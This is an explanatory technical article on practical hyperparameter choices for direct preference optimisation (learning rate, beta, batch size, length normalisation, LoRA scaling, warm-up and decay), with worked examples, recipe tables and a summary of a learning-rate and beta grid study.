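# Practical settings for direct preference optimisation: learning rate, batches, cached reference log-probabilities and label smoothing

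## What does a DPO run compute, and which settings does it expose?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection and then to answer requests through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations of good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise the language model's scores. DPO uses a fixed dataset of comparisons and a loss, a single number that training is designed to reduce, without a separate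 reward model or the sampling of new responses during training.

Many well-known models have been trained with DPO or a variant of it, including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also recalls that after the 2023 paper, practitioners took some months to work out the right data and hyperparameters (the numbers a developer fixes before training starts), in particular surprisingly low learning rates. DPO has few hyperparameters, and most of them also appear in any other kind of neural network training. Following a single pair of responses through the calculation helps show what each one does.

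### The pair and the two models

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the DPO program in the open-source library TRL, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Real pairs usually contain whole answers. Human annotators supplied the choices for the summaries and dialogues in the 2023 experiments. According to Lambert, a strong language model now rates the responses in most popular datasets. In both cases, the label records which response is better but not by how much.

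DPO uses two language models. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts, normally the SFT checkpoint (the saved model at the end of supervised fine-tuning). TRL uses the policy's initial state as the reference unless the user supplies another. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT checkpoint for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset, whose responses came from an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses alone. This made text like that in the dataset reasonably probable under the reference model.

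For every pair, the run needs the probability that each model assigns to each response. A language model assigns a probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny. Programs therefore use the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, given the prompt. A response of 100 tokens with a sequence log-probability of −120 averages −1.2 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.30 for each. The sum can only fall as a response gets longer, and unusual wording also lowers it, so it is a poor guide to quality on its own. For this reason, DPO compares the policy's value with the reference model's value for the same text.

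### The loss

Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the policy's probabilities and π_ref for those of the reference model. The margin h is

h = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response since training began. The second bracket is the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss for the pair is

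loss = −log σ(βh)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive number set by the developer. Logarithms are natural throughout.

This loss comes from the RLHF objective, which is to find the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. For any reward function r, the exact solution is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. This formula had been hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible response and takes too much computation to estimate well. Rafailov and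 colleagues noticed that Z cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, because both share it. The difference in rewards is then exactly βh. They assumed, as RLHF work commonly does, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The probability of the observed choice is therefore σ(βh), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm.

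The derivation also shows that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes the better response e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.5, the better response is only about 1.5 times as likely.

Now take one pair with β = 0.1. The chosen response has a sequence log-probability of −120 under the policy and −125 under the reference model, so the policy has raised it by 5. The rejected response has −140 under the policy and −137 under the reference model, a fall of 3. Then

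h = 5 − (−3) = 8, βh = 0.8, σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, loss = −log 0.69 ≈ 0.371

A margin of 8 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are e⁸, or about 3,000, times what they were under the reference model. The implied probability that an annotator would pick the chosen response is still only 69%, because DPO multiplies the margin by β = 0.1 before applying the logistic function.

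The same quantities appear in training logs under other names. TRL calls β times each bracket an implicit reward, so for this pair it would log a chosen reward of 0.5, a rejected reward of −0.3 and a reward margin of 0.8. The margin is βh, so anyone comparing runs with different values of β has to divide it by β to get h.

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical. Both brackets are therefore zero for every pair, so h = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. In its online course notes on DPO, walkinglabs gives this as the reason early logs often show a loss of about 0.69, and adds that a loss which then collapses towards zero can mean the model is memorising the pairs. If the first logged loss is well away from 0.693, the likely causes are a reference model that differs from the starting checkpoint, or a difference in how the program runs the two models.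 Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would have that effect, and TRL disables it by default in both models.

### The gradient

Training changes the policy's weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, backwards. For one pair the gradient is

∇loss = −β · σ(−βh) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

The reference model's terms have gone because its weights are frozen. The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the minus sign in front means that a step against the gradient moves the policy that way. (Anyone checking the formula in the appendix of the 2023 paper will find the argument of σ printed with its sign reversed; the paper's main text and Lambert's derivation both have it as here.)

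The factor σ(−βh), which Lambert's *Lecture 6* labels "how wrong", weights each pair. At the start of training it is 0.5 for every pair, so it weights them all equally. In the worked example it is σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to h = −8, the weight would be 0.69. For a pair already well separated, at h = 40, it would be about 0.018, and the pair would hardly affect the update. Pairs in the wrong order therefore affect the update more than pairs the policy has already learned, which is sensible when the labels are right. But a pair whose labels are swapped also keeps a high weight for as long as the policy disagrees with them. Label smoothing, a change to the loss that allows for some wrong labels, is meant to address this.

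Rafailov and colleagues have some evidence that the weight matters. They also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On Reddit posts, the resulting model produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated. Without a weight that shrinks as the model learns a pair, the loss keeps pushing the rejected response's log-probability down without limit. The printed samples come from a single task, but they were bad enough that the researchers dropped the method from their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

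β appears twice in the gradient, and its two appearances work against each other. As a multiplier in front, a larger β makes the first steps push harder: the coefficient β · σ(−βh) is 0.05 at the start with β = 0.1, and 0.25 with β = 0.5. Inside the weight, a larger β makes the push die away sooner. By h = 8 the coefficient has fallen to about 0.031 with β = 0.1, but to about 0.009 with β = 0.5. This is how a large β holds the policy near the reference model in practice, since a small margin is enough to satisfy the loss.

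The loss depends only on h, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming more probable. If the policy lowered the chosen response from −125 to −130 and the rejected one from −137 to −150, h would still be 8 and the loss still 0.371. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically widens the gap between the two by suppressing the rejected response. Lambert shows a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the reward margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift down. The chosen log-probability is therefore worth watching separately from the margin.

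### One optimiser step

A real run handles many pairs at a time. The global batch size is the number of pairs that contribute to each weight update. GPU memory often cannot hold them all at once, so each GPU works on a smaller group, called a micro-batch. The program may add up gradients over several micro-batches before it updates the weights, which is called gradient accumulation. One complete step goes as follows.

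1. The program runs the reference model on both responses of each pair and keeps the two sequence log-probabilities (−125 and −137 in the example). These values never change during the run, so a program can also compute them once for the whole dataset and store them in a reference cache.
2. It runs the policy on the same text and gets two more numbers (−120 and −140), this time keeping the intermediate results that the gradient calculation will need.
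3. It combines the four numbers into h, applies β and the logistic function, and averages the losses over the batch. The loss function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, from a library for fine-tuning language models, takes exactly these four inputs, with β and the label smoothing value as its only settings.
4. It works backwards through the policy to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The reference model needs no such pass.
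5. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, updates the policy. The learning rate scales the size of the change.

The table shows where each setting fits in that sequence. The 2023 defaults come from the implementation appendix of Rafailov and colleagues, and the last column gives TRL's current defaults. The notation 1e-6 means 0.000001.

| Setting | Where it acts | Default in 2023 | Default in TRL now |
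|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cache | Step 1: stored values replace the reference pass | Unspecified | Off |
| Batch size | Steps 1 to 4: number of pairs behind each update | 64 | 8 per GPU, no accumulation |
| β | Step 3: multiplies the margin | 0.1 (0.5 for Reddit summaries) | 0.1 |
| Label smoothing | Step 3: alters the loss to allow for wrong labels | None | 0 |
| Optimiser | Step 5: turns gradients into weight changes | RMSprop | AdamW |
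| Learning rate | Step 5: scales the weight change | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Warm-up | Step 5: raises the learning rate gradually at the start | Linear from 0 over 150 steps | None |

RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and AdamW does much the same with a smoothed version of the gradient. The 150-step warm-up covers 9,600 pairs at a batch size of 64, or about 6% of one pass through the 170,000 dialogues in the Anthropic dataset. TRL's batch size depends on the number of GPUs. Eight GPUs give the original 64 pairs per update, but a single GPU gives 8, so each pass makes eight times as many updates at the same learning rate.

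The 2023 defaults are best read as settings that gave good results on a few small models with little searching. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. But Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune β for that experiment, and their largest model had six billion parameters. The paper's only systematic sweep of β, over 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, was on a toy task of writing film reviews with positive sentiment.

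They also apply only to the loss defined above, which not all programs called DPO use. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, documentation from Ai2, the research institute behind Tülu and Olmo, describes a trainer that uses a length-normalised loss by default. This loss uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. If both responses in the worked example were 100 tokens long, the margin of 8 would become 0.08, and with β = 0.1 the loss would be about 0.689, barely below its starting value. The same β would therefore have a quite different effect in the two kinds of run.

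## Why are DPO learning rates so small?

Developers usually run DPO at a lower learning rate than the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for post-training Llama 3.1, used 5e-6 for SFT and 5e-7 for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 2e-6 and 2e-7 on the 70-billion-parameter model. One reason for low rates is that the standard DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so small changes in each token can add up to a large change in the margin. Tülu 3's final runs used the length-normalised loss, which weakens this effect for all but short responses, so the summing cannot explain their tenfold difference in rates.

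### From a small step to a large margin

Take a pair in which both responses have 300 tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.05. A token that started with a probability of 0.30 now has about 0.315 in the chosen response, or 0.285 in the rejected one. With β = 0.1,

h = 300 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.05 = 30

βh = 3, loss = −log σ(3) ≈ 0.049, gradient weight = σ(−3) ≈ 0.05

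The loss has fallen by about 93% from its starting value of 0.693, and the pair now has a tenth of its original weight in the gradient. If the responses had only 30 tokens each, the same change per token would give h = 3 and a weight of 0.43, which is still most of the original 0.5.

RMSprop and AdamW divide each gradient by its own recent size, so the size of the summed loss does not by itself call for a lower rate. Early in a run, either optimiser changes most weights by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the loss is a sum or an average. But the same change in the weights achieves more in DPO than in SFT. Suppose that one step improves every token's log-probability by 0.005 in the right direction. An SFT loss is usually an average per token, so ten such steps might take it from 1.20 to 1.15, with most of the learning still ahead. DPO sums over tokens, so each step would add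 3 to h, and after ten steps the pair would be almost finished. At ten times the learning rate, a single step would be enough, with nearly the whole dataset still to come.

Real tokens do not all move together like this. But the preferred responses in one dataset tend to share similar habits, so a step that widens the margin on one batch often widens it on later batches too.

### What goes wrong when the steps are too large

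The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less probable. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a 300-token chosen response that averages −1.2 per token can gain at most 360, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. The two responses answer the same prompt and often share wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. Researchers call this simultaneous fall likelihood displacement.

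Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT for one pass through UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared each token's log-probability before and after. Across 58,655 response tokens, the trained Mistral model's log-probabilities were on average 0.30 lower than the reference model's, which would be a fall of about 89 over a 300-token response. But the log-probabilities of about 5% of the tokens fell by more than 2, and multiplying the number of these tokens by their average drop gives roughly two-thirds of the net fall. In the OLMo model, fewer than 2% of the tokens account for a similar share.

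More than half of Mistral's outliers were fragments of words, and the most frequent outliers included full stops, line breaks and "the". Im and colleagues suggest that tokens which were already improbable dominate the gradient. This is plausible because a small increase in a token's score at the model's output layer raises its log-probability by (1 − p) times that increase, where p is the token's current probability. The same small increase therefore raises the log-probability of a token at 0.01 about 99 times as much as that of a token at 0.99. This would also explain how a model can write better answers while the chosen responses become less likely, since most of the tokens in them have barely changed.

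The three models still did better on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 and a correction removes the advantage of length. Mistral's win rate rose from 18.2% to 23.7%, Llama's from 18.8% to 21.7% and OLMo's from 4.5% to 9.0%. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss to make the chosen responses more likely gave lower win rates than DPO alone, at 20.1% for Mistral and 2.7% for OLMo. A falling chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to look more closely at a run, but it doesn't prove that the run has failed.

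There is a risk when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability. A model's probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset, and the DPO loss doesn't measure whether those are any good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections on average. After SFT on the three-section responses it wrote 4.4, which is closer to its training examples, as expected. After DPO it wrote 81.1, and almost every word became a new heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of sections left it at 6.1.

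This shows that DPO pushes the policy in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, and that the policy can go well past the chosen response. The learning rate and the number of steps help determine how far it goes. However, this was not a test of the learning rate, and real pairs differ in many ways at once.

A shift towards longer answers causes the most concern, because human and model judges both tend to prefer them. The summed loss adds its own length bias. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. Then h = 8 − 4 = 4, so the loss falls although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. Policies also learn a preference for detail quickly. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on pairs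 that differed in verbosity or in coherence. After about 69 steps on verbosity, the policy had moved in the right direction on 86% of held-out pairs, compared with 66% after about 58 steps on coherence.

DPO can also weaken abilities learned in earlier training. In experiments by Im and colleagues, average scores on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 2.8 points for Mistral, 3.3 for Llama and 1.6 for OLMo. The learning rates were only 1e-7 to 3e-7, so a low rate alone does not prevent such losses. β was also low, at 0.01 to 0.03, which only weakly constrains the policy to stay close to the reference model. The researchers had selected both settings for chat quality. The worst DPO run that Lambert and colleagues report scored 46.8 on their benchmark average, compared with 55.7 for the SFT checkpoint it started from.

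Even a careful DPO run can raise some scores and lower others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's open models, gives scores before and after DPO for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its scores rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark and from 69.6 to 74.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, but fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on the easier MATH benchmark and from 77.9 to 75.9 on instruction following.

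### Reading the training logs

The chosen and rejected rewards in the logs are the most direct sign of likelihood displacement. Dividing a reward by β gives the change in sequence log-probability, so a chosen reward of −1.5 at β = 0.1 means a fall of 15, or 0.05 per token over 300 tokens. If both rewards fall while the gap between them grows, the policy is suppressing both responses. But the logged value is an average over responses and tokens, so a slight fall everywhere looks the same as the collapse in a few tokens that Im and colleagues found.

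The reward margin measures how far the policy has moved in the intended direction, but a few pairs can dominate its average. Bhandari and colleagues trained a model first to be helpful and then to be harmless, and measured helpfulness after each stage against the original model. During the second stage, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while the share of pairs with a positive margin fell by 9.9 percentage points. In another of their experiments, the quarter of pairs that the policy already ranked most confidently gained about 1.03 per token, while the least confident quarter gained 0.02.

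Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so it counts every pair equally and avoids that problem. But it only measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model puts the chosen response 3 below the rejected one in log-probability, and the policy puts it 1 below. The pair counts as correct, with h = 2, although the rejected response is still more likely under the policy. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama-3-8B model using the DPO settings of Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023. At the end of training, the policy gave the chosen response the higher log-probability in only 55.9% of evaluation pairs. Length will explain some of the other pairs, since a good long answer can easily have a lower total log-probability than a poor short one.

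The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. It tends to shrink as pairs reach large margins. A sudden spike points to an unusual batch, perhaps one with very long responses or with labels that strongly conflict with the policy's ranking. The norm is a poor guide to how far the weights move, because AdamW rescales the gradient before updating them.

A guide from Thinking Machines lists the usual metrics (loss, accuracy, margin, and the chosen and rejected rewards), and a program can compute all of them from the fixed pairs without sampling any text from the policy. The model that turned nearly every word into a heading could have scored very well on them. Developers therefore also need to sample responses from saved checkpoints. For *Olmo 3*, the developers chose between checkpoints with a suite of benchmarks and then read answers to a set of informal test questions. They also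 found early stopping important and tuned the size of the dataset.

### Length-normalised DPO and the scale of β

Many recent recipes use the length-normalised loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses both this and the summed loss in its experiments, divides each response's policy-minus-reference difference by the number of tokens in that response. The margin becomes

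h_norm = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)] / |y⁺| − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)] / |y⁻|

Here |y| is the number of tokens. In the example where the log-probability of every token rose by 0.02 in both a long chosen response and a short rejected one, h_norm is zero, so this uniform increase no longer lowers the loss.

The values of h_norm are much smaller than those of h, so β has to be larger to compensate. When both responses have L tokens, a length-normalised run with a given β has the same loss as a summed run with β/L. The common choice of β = 5 therefore corresponds to a summed β of about 0.017 for responses of 300 tokens, and to 0.1 only for responses of 50 tokens. In the first example, a change of 0.05 per token in each direction gives h_norm = 0.1 and, with β = 5, a gradient weight of σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.05 for the summed loss with β = 0.1. The policy would have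 to move six times as far per token to reduce the weight to 0.05. At this length, a length-normalised β of 5 therefore constrains the policy less than a summed β of 0.1.

Published β values reflect the difference in scale. Yuan and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 for standard losses, and 2 and 10 for length-normalised ones. Im and colleagues selected 0.01 or 0.03 for plain DPO, and 1 or 3 for a length-normalised version with an extra penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability near its starting value.

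The evidence that length normalisation gives better models is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lambert and colleagues adopted it after an early comparison in which it was the only method to beat the SFT checkpoint, scoring 57.3 against 55.7. But they list six settings for it and only one for plain DPO, which scored 55.2 after three epochs. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, the length-normalised run with β = 5 scored 53.4. The winning run lasted one epoch, and they report no one-epoch run of plain DPO. Yuan and colleagues left length normalisation out of their own method because they considered it too sensitive to its settings.

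### Published recipes

The table compares learning rates across recipes, starting with *OLMo* (2024), the report on Ai2's first open model. It also includes an example from AWS's *DPO*, the manual page for Amazon's hosted training service. β values marked "norm." are for the length-normalised loss, although for *Olmo 3* they only appear to be, judging by their size. Recipes marked LoRA train only small added matrices.

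| Recipe | Model size | SFT rate | DPO rate | β | Schedule, warm-up and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMo* | 7B | 2e-6 | 5e-7 | 0.1 | Linear decay, 10% warm-up, 3 epochs |
| Lambert and colleagues | 8B | 5e-6 | 5e-7 | 5 (norm.) | Linear decay, 10% warm-up, 1 epoch |
| Lambert and colleagues | 70B | 2e-6 | 2e-7 | 5 (norm.) | Linear decay, 10% warm-up, 1 epoch |
| *Olmo 3*, Think | 7B | Merge of runs at two rates | 8e-8 | 5 (norm.) | 1 epoch |
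| *Olmo 3*, Think | 32B | Merge of runs at two rates | 7e-8 | 5 (norm.) | 1 epoch |
| Yuan and colleagues | 7B and 8B | 2e-5 | 5e-7 or 1e-6 | 0.01 or 0.1 | Cosine decay, 10% warm-up, 1 epoch |
| Im and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Started from public models | 1e-7 or 3e-7 | 0.01 or 0.03 | Cosine decay, 1 epoch |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 8B, LoRA | Started from a public chat model | 5e-5 | 0.3 | Cosine decay, 10% warm-up, 1 epoch |
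| AWS, example | 8B, LoRA | Started from a public chat model | 1e-5 | 0.01 | 2 epochs |

The DPO rate is lower than the SFT rate in every recipe that gives both. The ratio of SFT rate to DPO rate is 4 for the first OLMo, 10 for Tülu 3, and 20 or 40 for Yuan and colleagues. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which trains models to keep to a given set of facts, also has a ratio of 10, with 1e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for length-normalised DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) has a ratio of only 2, reporting best results at 4e-6 for SFT and 2e-6 for DPO, and notes that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than the Llama 3.1 models in Tülu 3. Dividing the SFT rate by ten is a reasonable first guess, but the ratio varies too much across these recipes to treat that as a rule.

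Most of the full-training DPO rates lie between 1e-7 and 1e-6. The *Olmo 3* reasoning models used lower rates. Model size cannot be the whole reason, because the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model in the same family used 1e-6, more than twelve times the rate of its Think counterpart. The Think models train on long reasoning traces, which would matter a great deal for a loss summed over tokens, but length normalisation should remove most of that effect. The cause is probably something else, perhaps the data or the SFT checkpoint. The developers chose the Think rates by sweeping over several values, and such controlled comparisons are better evidence than a list of final settings.

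### Why LoRA runs use higher rates

The two LoRA recipes in the table use rates of 1e-5 and 5e-5, which would be very high for full training. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + (α/r)BA. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and the developer sets the scaling factor α. B normally starts at zero, so the policy starts out identical to the reference model.

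A rough calculation shows why the same learning rate has a smaller effect in LoRA than in full training. Consider a layer with 4,096 inputs, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and suppose the first step changes every trainable number by the learning rate η. In full training, each output depends on 4,096 weights, all of which can move in the helpful direction, so the output changes by about 4,096η times the size of a typical input. In LoRA, A reduces the 4,096 inputs to r numbers, and only the r entries in one row of B can change the output on the first step. If those r numbers are about as large as the inputs, the output changes by about (α/r) × r × η = αη times the size of a typical input. Bhandari and colleagues used r = 32 and α = 128, which gives 128η, or one thirty-second of the change in full training.

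By this estimate, a full-training rate of 1e-6 corresponds to a LoRA rate of about 3e-5, which is close to the 5e-5 they chose. The estimate holds only for the first step, because A also starts to change once B is no longer zero, but it still explains why a LoRA rate ten or more times higher need not be more aggressive. LoRA also trains far fewer parameters, here about 84 million, or 1% of the model.

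A LoRA learning rate is hard to interpret without its α and rank. AWS says the effective learning rate scales with α divided by the rank, so raising α from 32 to 128 at rank 32 has much the same effect as quadrupling the rate. AWS accepts rates from 5e-7 to 1e-4 for both LoRA and full training, but the top of that range is a hundred times the usual full-training rate. Anyone switching a configuration from LoRA to full training also needs to lower the rate.

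### Warm-up, decay and clipping in a short run

DPO runs are short. Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs at 128 pairs per update, or about 2,100 updates. Yuan and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs at the same batch size, or about 480 updates. The runs by Bhandari and colleagues ranged from 58 to 875 updates. In runs this short, a poor start takes up a substantial share of the training.

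Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from near zero to its peak. On the first update, AdamW's averages come from only one batch, so they cannot separate a consistent gradient from noise, and nearly every weight changes by the full learning rate. The DPO gradient weight is also 0.5 for every pair, because no pair has built up a margin yet. A 10% warm-up keeps these early steps small for about 210 updates in the Tülu 3 run and 48 in a 480-update run. In the shortest run by Bhandari and colleagues, it lasts only about six updates, which leaves little time for AdamW's averages to improve.

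After warm-up, most recipes lower the learning rate steadily towards zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve. This decay ensures that the run slows down. With AdamW, the shrinking gradient weights only partly slow it, because the optimiser divides by the recent size of the gradient. When all gradients shrink together, the steps gradually return to their former size. At AdamW's usual setting, the running average of gradient size covers roughly the last thousand updates. Large early gradients therefore keep the steps smaller throughout a run of a few hundred updates, but have much less effect by the end of a run of two thousand.

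Warm-up followed by decay to zero also reduces the average rate to half the peak. With a peak of 5e-7 and 480 updates, a weight that moved in the same direction at every update would change by about 480 × 2.5e-7 = 0.00012. Most weights change by much less, and 16-bit numbers may be too coarse to represent such small changes.

Gradient clipping caps the gradient norm. With a limit of 1.0, which Bhandari and colleagues used, clipping multiplies a gradient of norm 5 by 0.2 and leaves its direction unchanged. This helps with the occasional batch whose extreme gradient could otherwise distort AdamW's averages for many updates. Clipping is not a substitute for a lower learning rate, because if every batch exceeds the limit by a similar factor, it scales all the gradients down alike and AdamW's division largely cancels the effect. The first OLMo recipe lists its clipping value as 0, which by convention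 turns clipping off, and relies on a low peak rate, warm-up and linear decay.

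## How should the learning rate and β be chosen for a given model and dataset?

Published recipes give settings that worked for particular models on particular data. Anyone training a different model has to search for settings, varying the learning rate and β together because the best value of each depends on the other.

### How the learning rate and β interact

AdamW's rescaling largely cancels the β in front of the DPO gradient, so the learning rate sets how fast the margin h grows early in a run. β has little effect until h is large enough to bring the gradient weight σ(−βh) well below 0.5, which happens sooner when β is higher.

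Suppose a run at 1e-6 ends with an average margin of 50, and the margin grows in proportion to the learning rate. Four combinations of learning rate and β would then give the following results.

| Learning rate | β | Final h | βh | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 1e-6 | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4e-6 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
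| 4e-6 | 0.04 | 200 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

In a real run the margin grows more slowly as the weights fall, so the last row overstates the drop. But the table shows why tuning one setting at a time can mislead. With a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-6, pairs still have most of their influence at the end of the run. With the same β at 4e-6, they have only a quarter of it left. Sweeping β at one learning rate finds the best β for that rate, but a different combination of the two may work better.

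The table also shows a problem with choosing the learning rate and β by their loss. A rate of 1e-6 with β = 0.04 and a rate of 4e-6 with β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.127, but the run with the higher rate moved the log-probabilities four times as far from the reference model.

### A grid across model sizes

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint search over learning rate and β on five models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs from the developers of *Olmo 3*. The researchers trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1e-6, 2e-6 or 4e-6) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). They added further settings when a model's results suggested looking outside this grid, such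 as lower learning rates for the larger models, bringing the total to between 10 and 18 settings per model size.

They also ran the nine core settings on three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B) and repeated them for all five Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback. The grids total 142 training runs. Training and evaluation took 11,849 hours on H100 GPUs. All runs used the standard summed loss, 128 pairs per update, one pass through the data, a 10% warm-up and linear decay.

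The evaluation covered eleven benchmarks. Seven are static: a program checks the output against fixed answers or rules. They cover science questions at two levels, mathematical word problems, common sense, physical reasoning, truthfulness and format instructions. The other four, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating, are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges free-form responses. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B judged the same responses separately. The chat results below come from the Qwen judge unless stated otherwise.

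Elo ratings express win rates as points, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. Across 16 settings of learning rate and β for the 4B model, the best was about 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons between the two. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst finished about 120 points below the SFT checkpoint, so a poor choice of learning rate and β can leave the model worse than it was before DPO.

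Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so neighbouring settings in the grid could easily have ranked differently by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 295 points, however.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

The cheapest way to choose would be to compute the DPO loss on held-out pairs and take the setting with the lowest value. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with 1,300 held-out pairs. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that model's settings, and averaged these numbers over the benchmarks. They then measured the cost of a choice as its regret:

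regret = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

If the best setting scores 1.2, the worst −1.8 and the chosen one 0.3, the regret is 0.9 / 3.0 = 0.3. A regret of 0 means the chosen setting was the best available, and 1 means it was the worst.

Across the five model sizes, choosing the setting by validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, choosing at random would give a mean regret of 0.50. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest validation loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

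Differences in β explain some of this, because the same policy has a different loss under a different β. But comparing only runs with equal β did not solve the problem. Within each β, the rank correlation between low validation loss and the score on all benchmarks was −0.67 at 0.6B, 0.05 at 4B and 0.67 at 14B (1 means both measures put the settings in the same order, −1 means the order is reversed and 0 means there is no relation). Pair accuracy on the training data, which does not depend on the scale of β, ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00), but it was no use for the larger three (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11). The individual values are rough because each β was tested with only a few learning rates.

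Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, describe a similar mismatch in Mistral-7B. When they varied β, the training curves and the results on held-out data from the same source looked alike, but MT-Bench scores differed sharply. The model did fairly well at β = 0.01 and much worse at the other values, some of which left it below the SFT checkpoint. They did not report a joint search over β and learning rate, so some of the poor values might have done better at a different rate.

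The likely reason is that held-out pairs, like the training metrics, contain nothing that the trained policy wrote itself.

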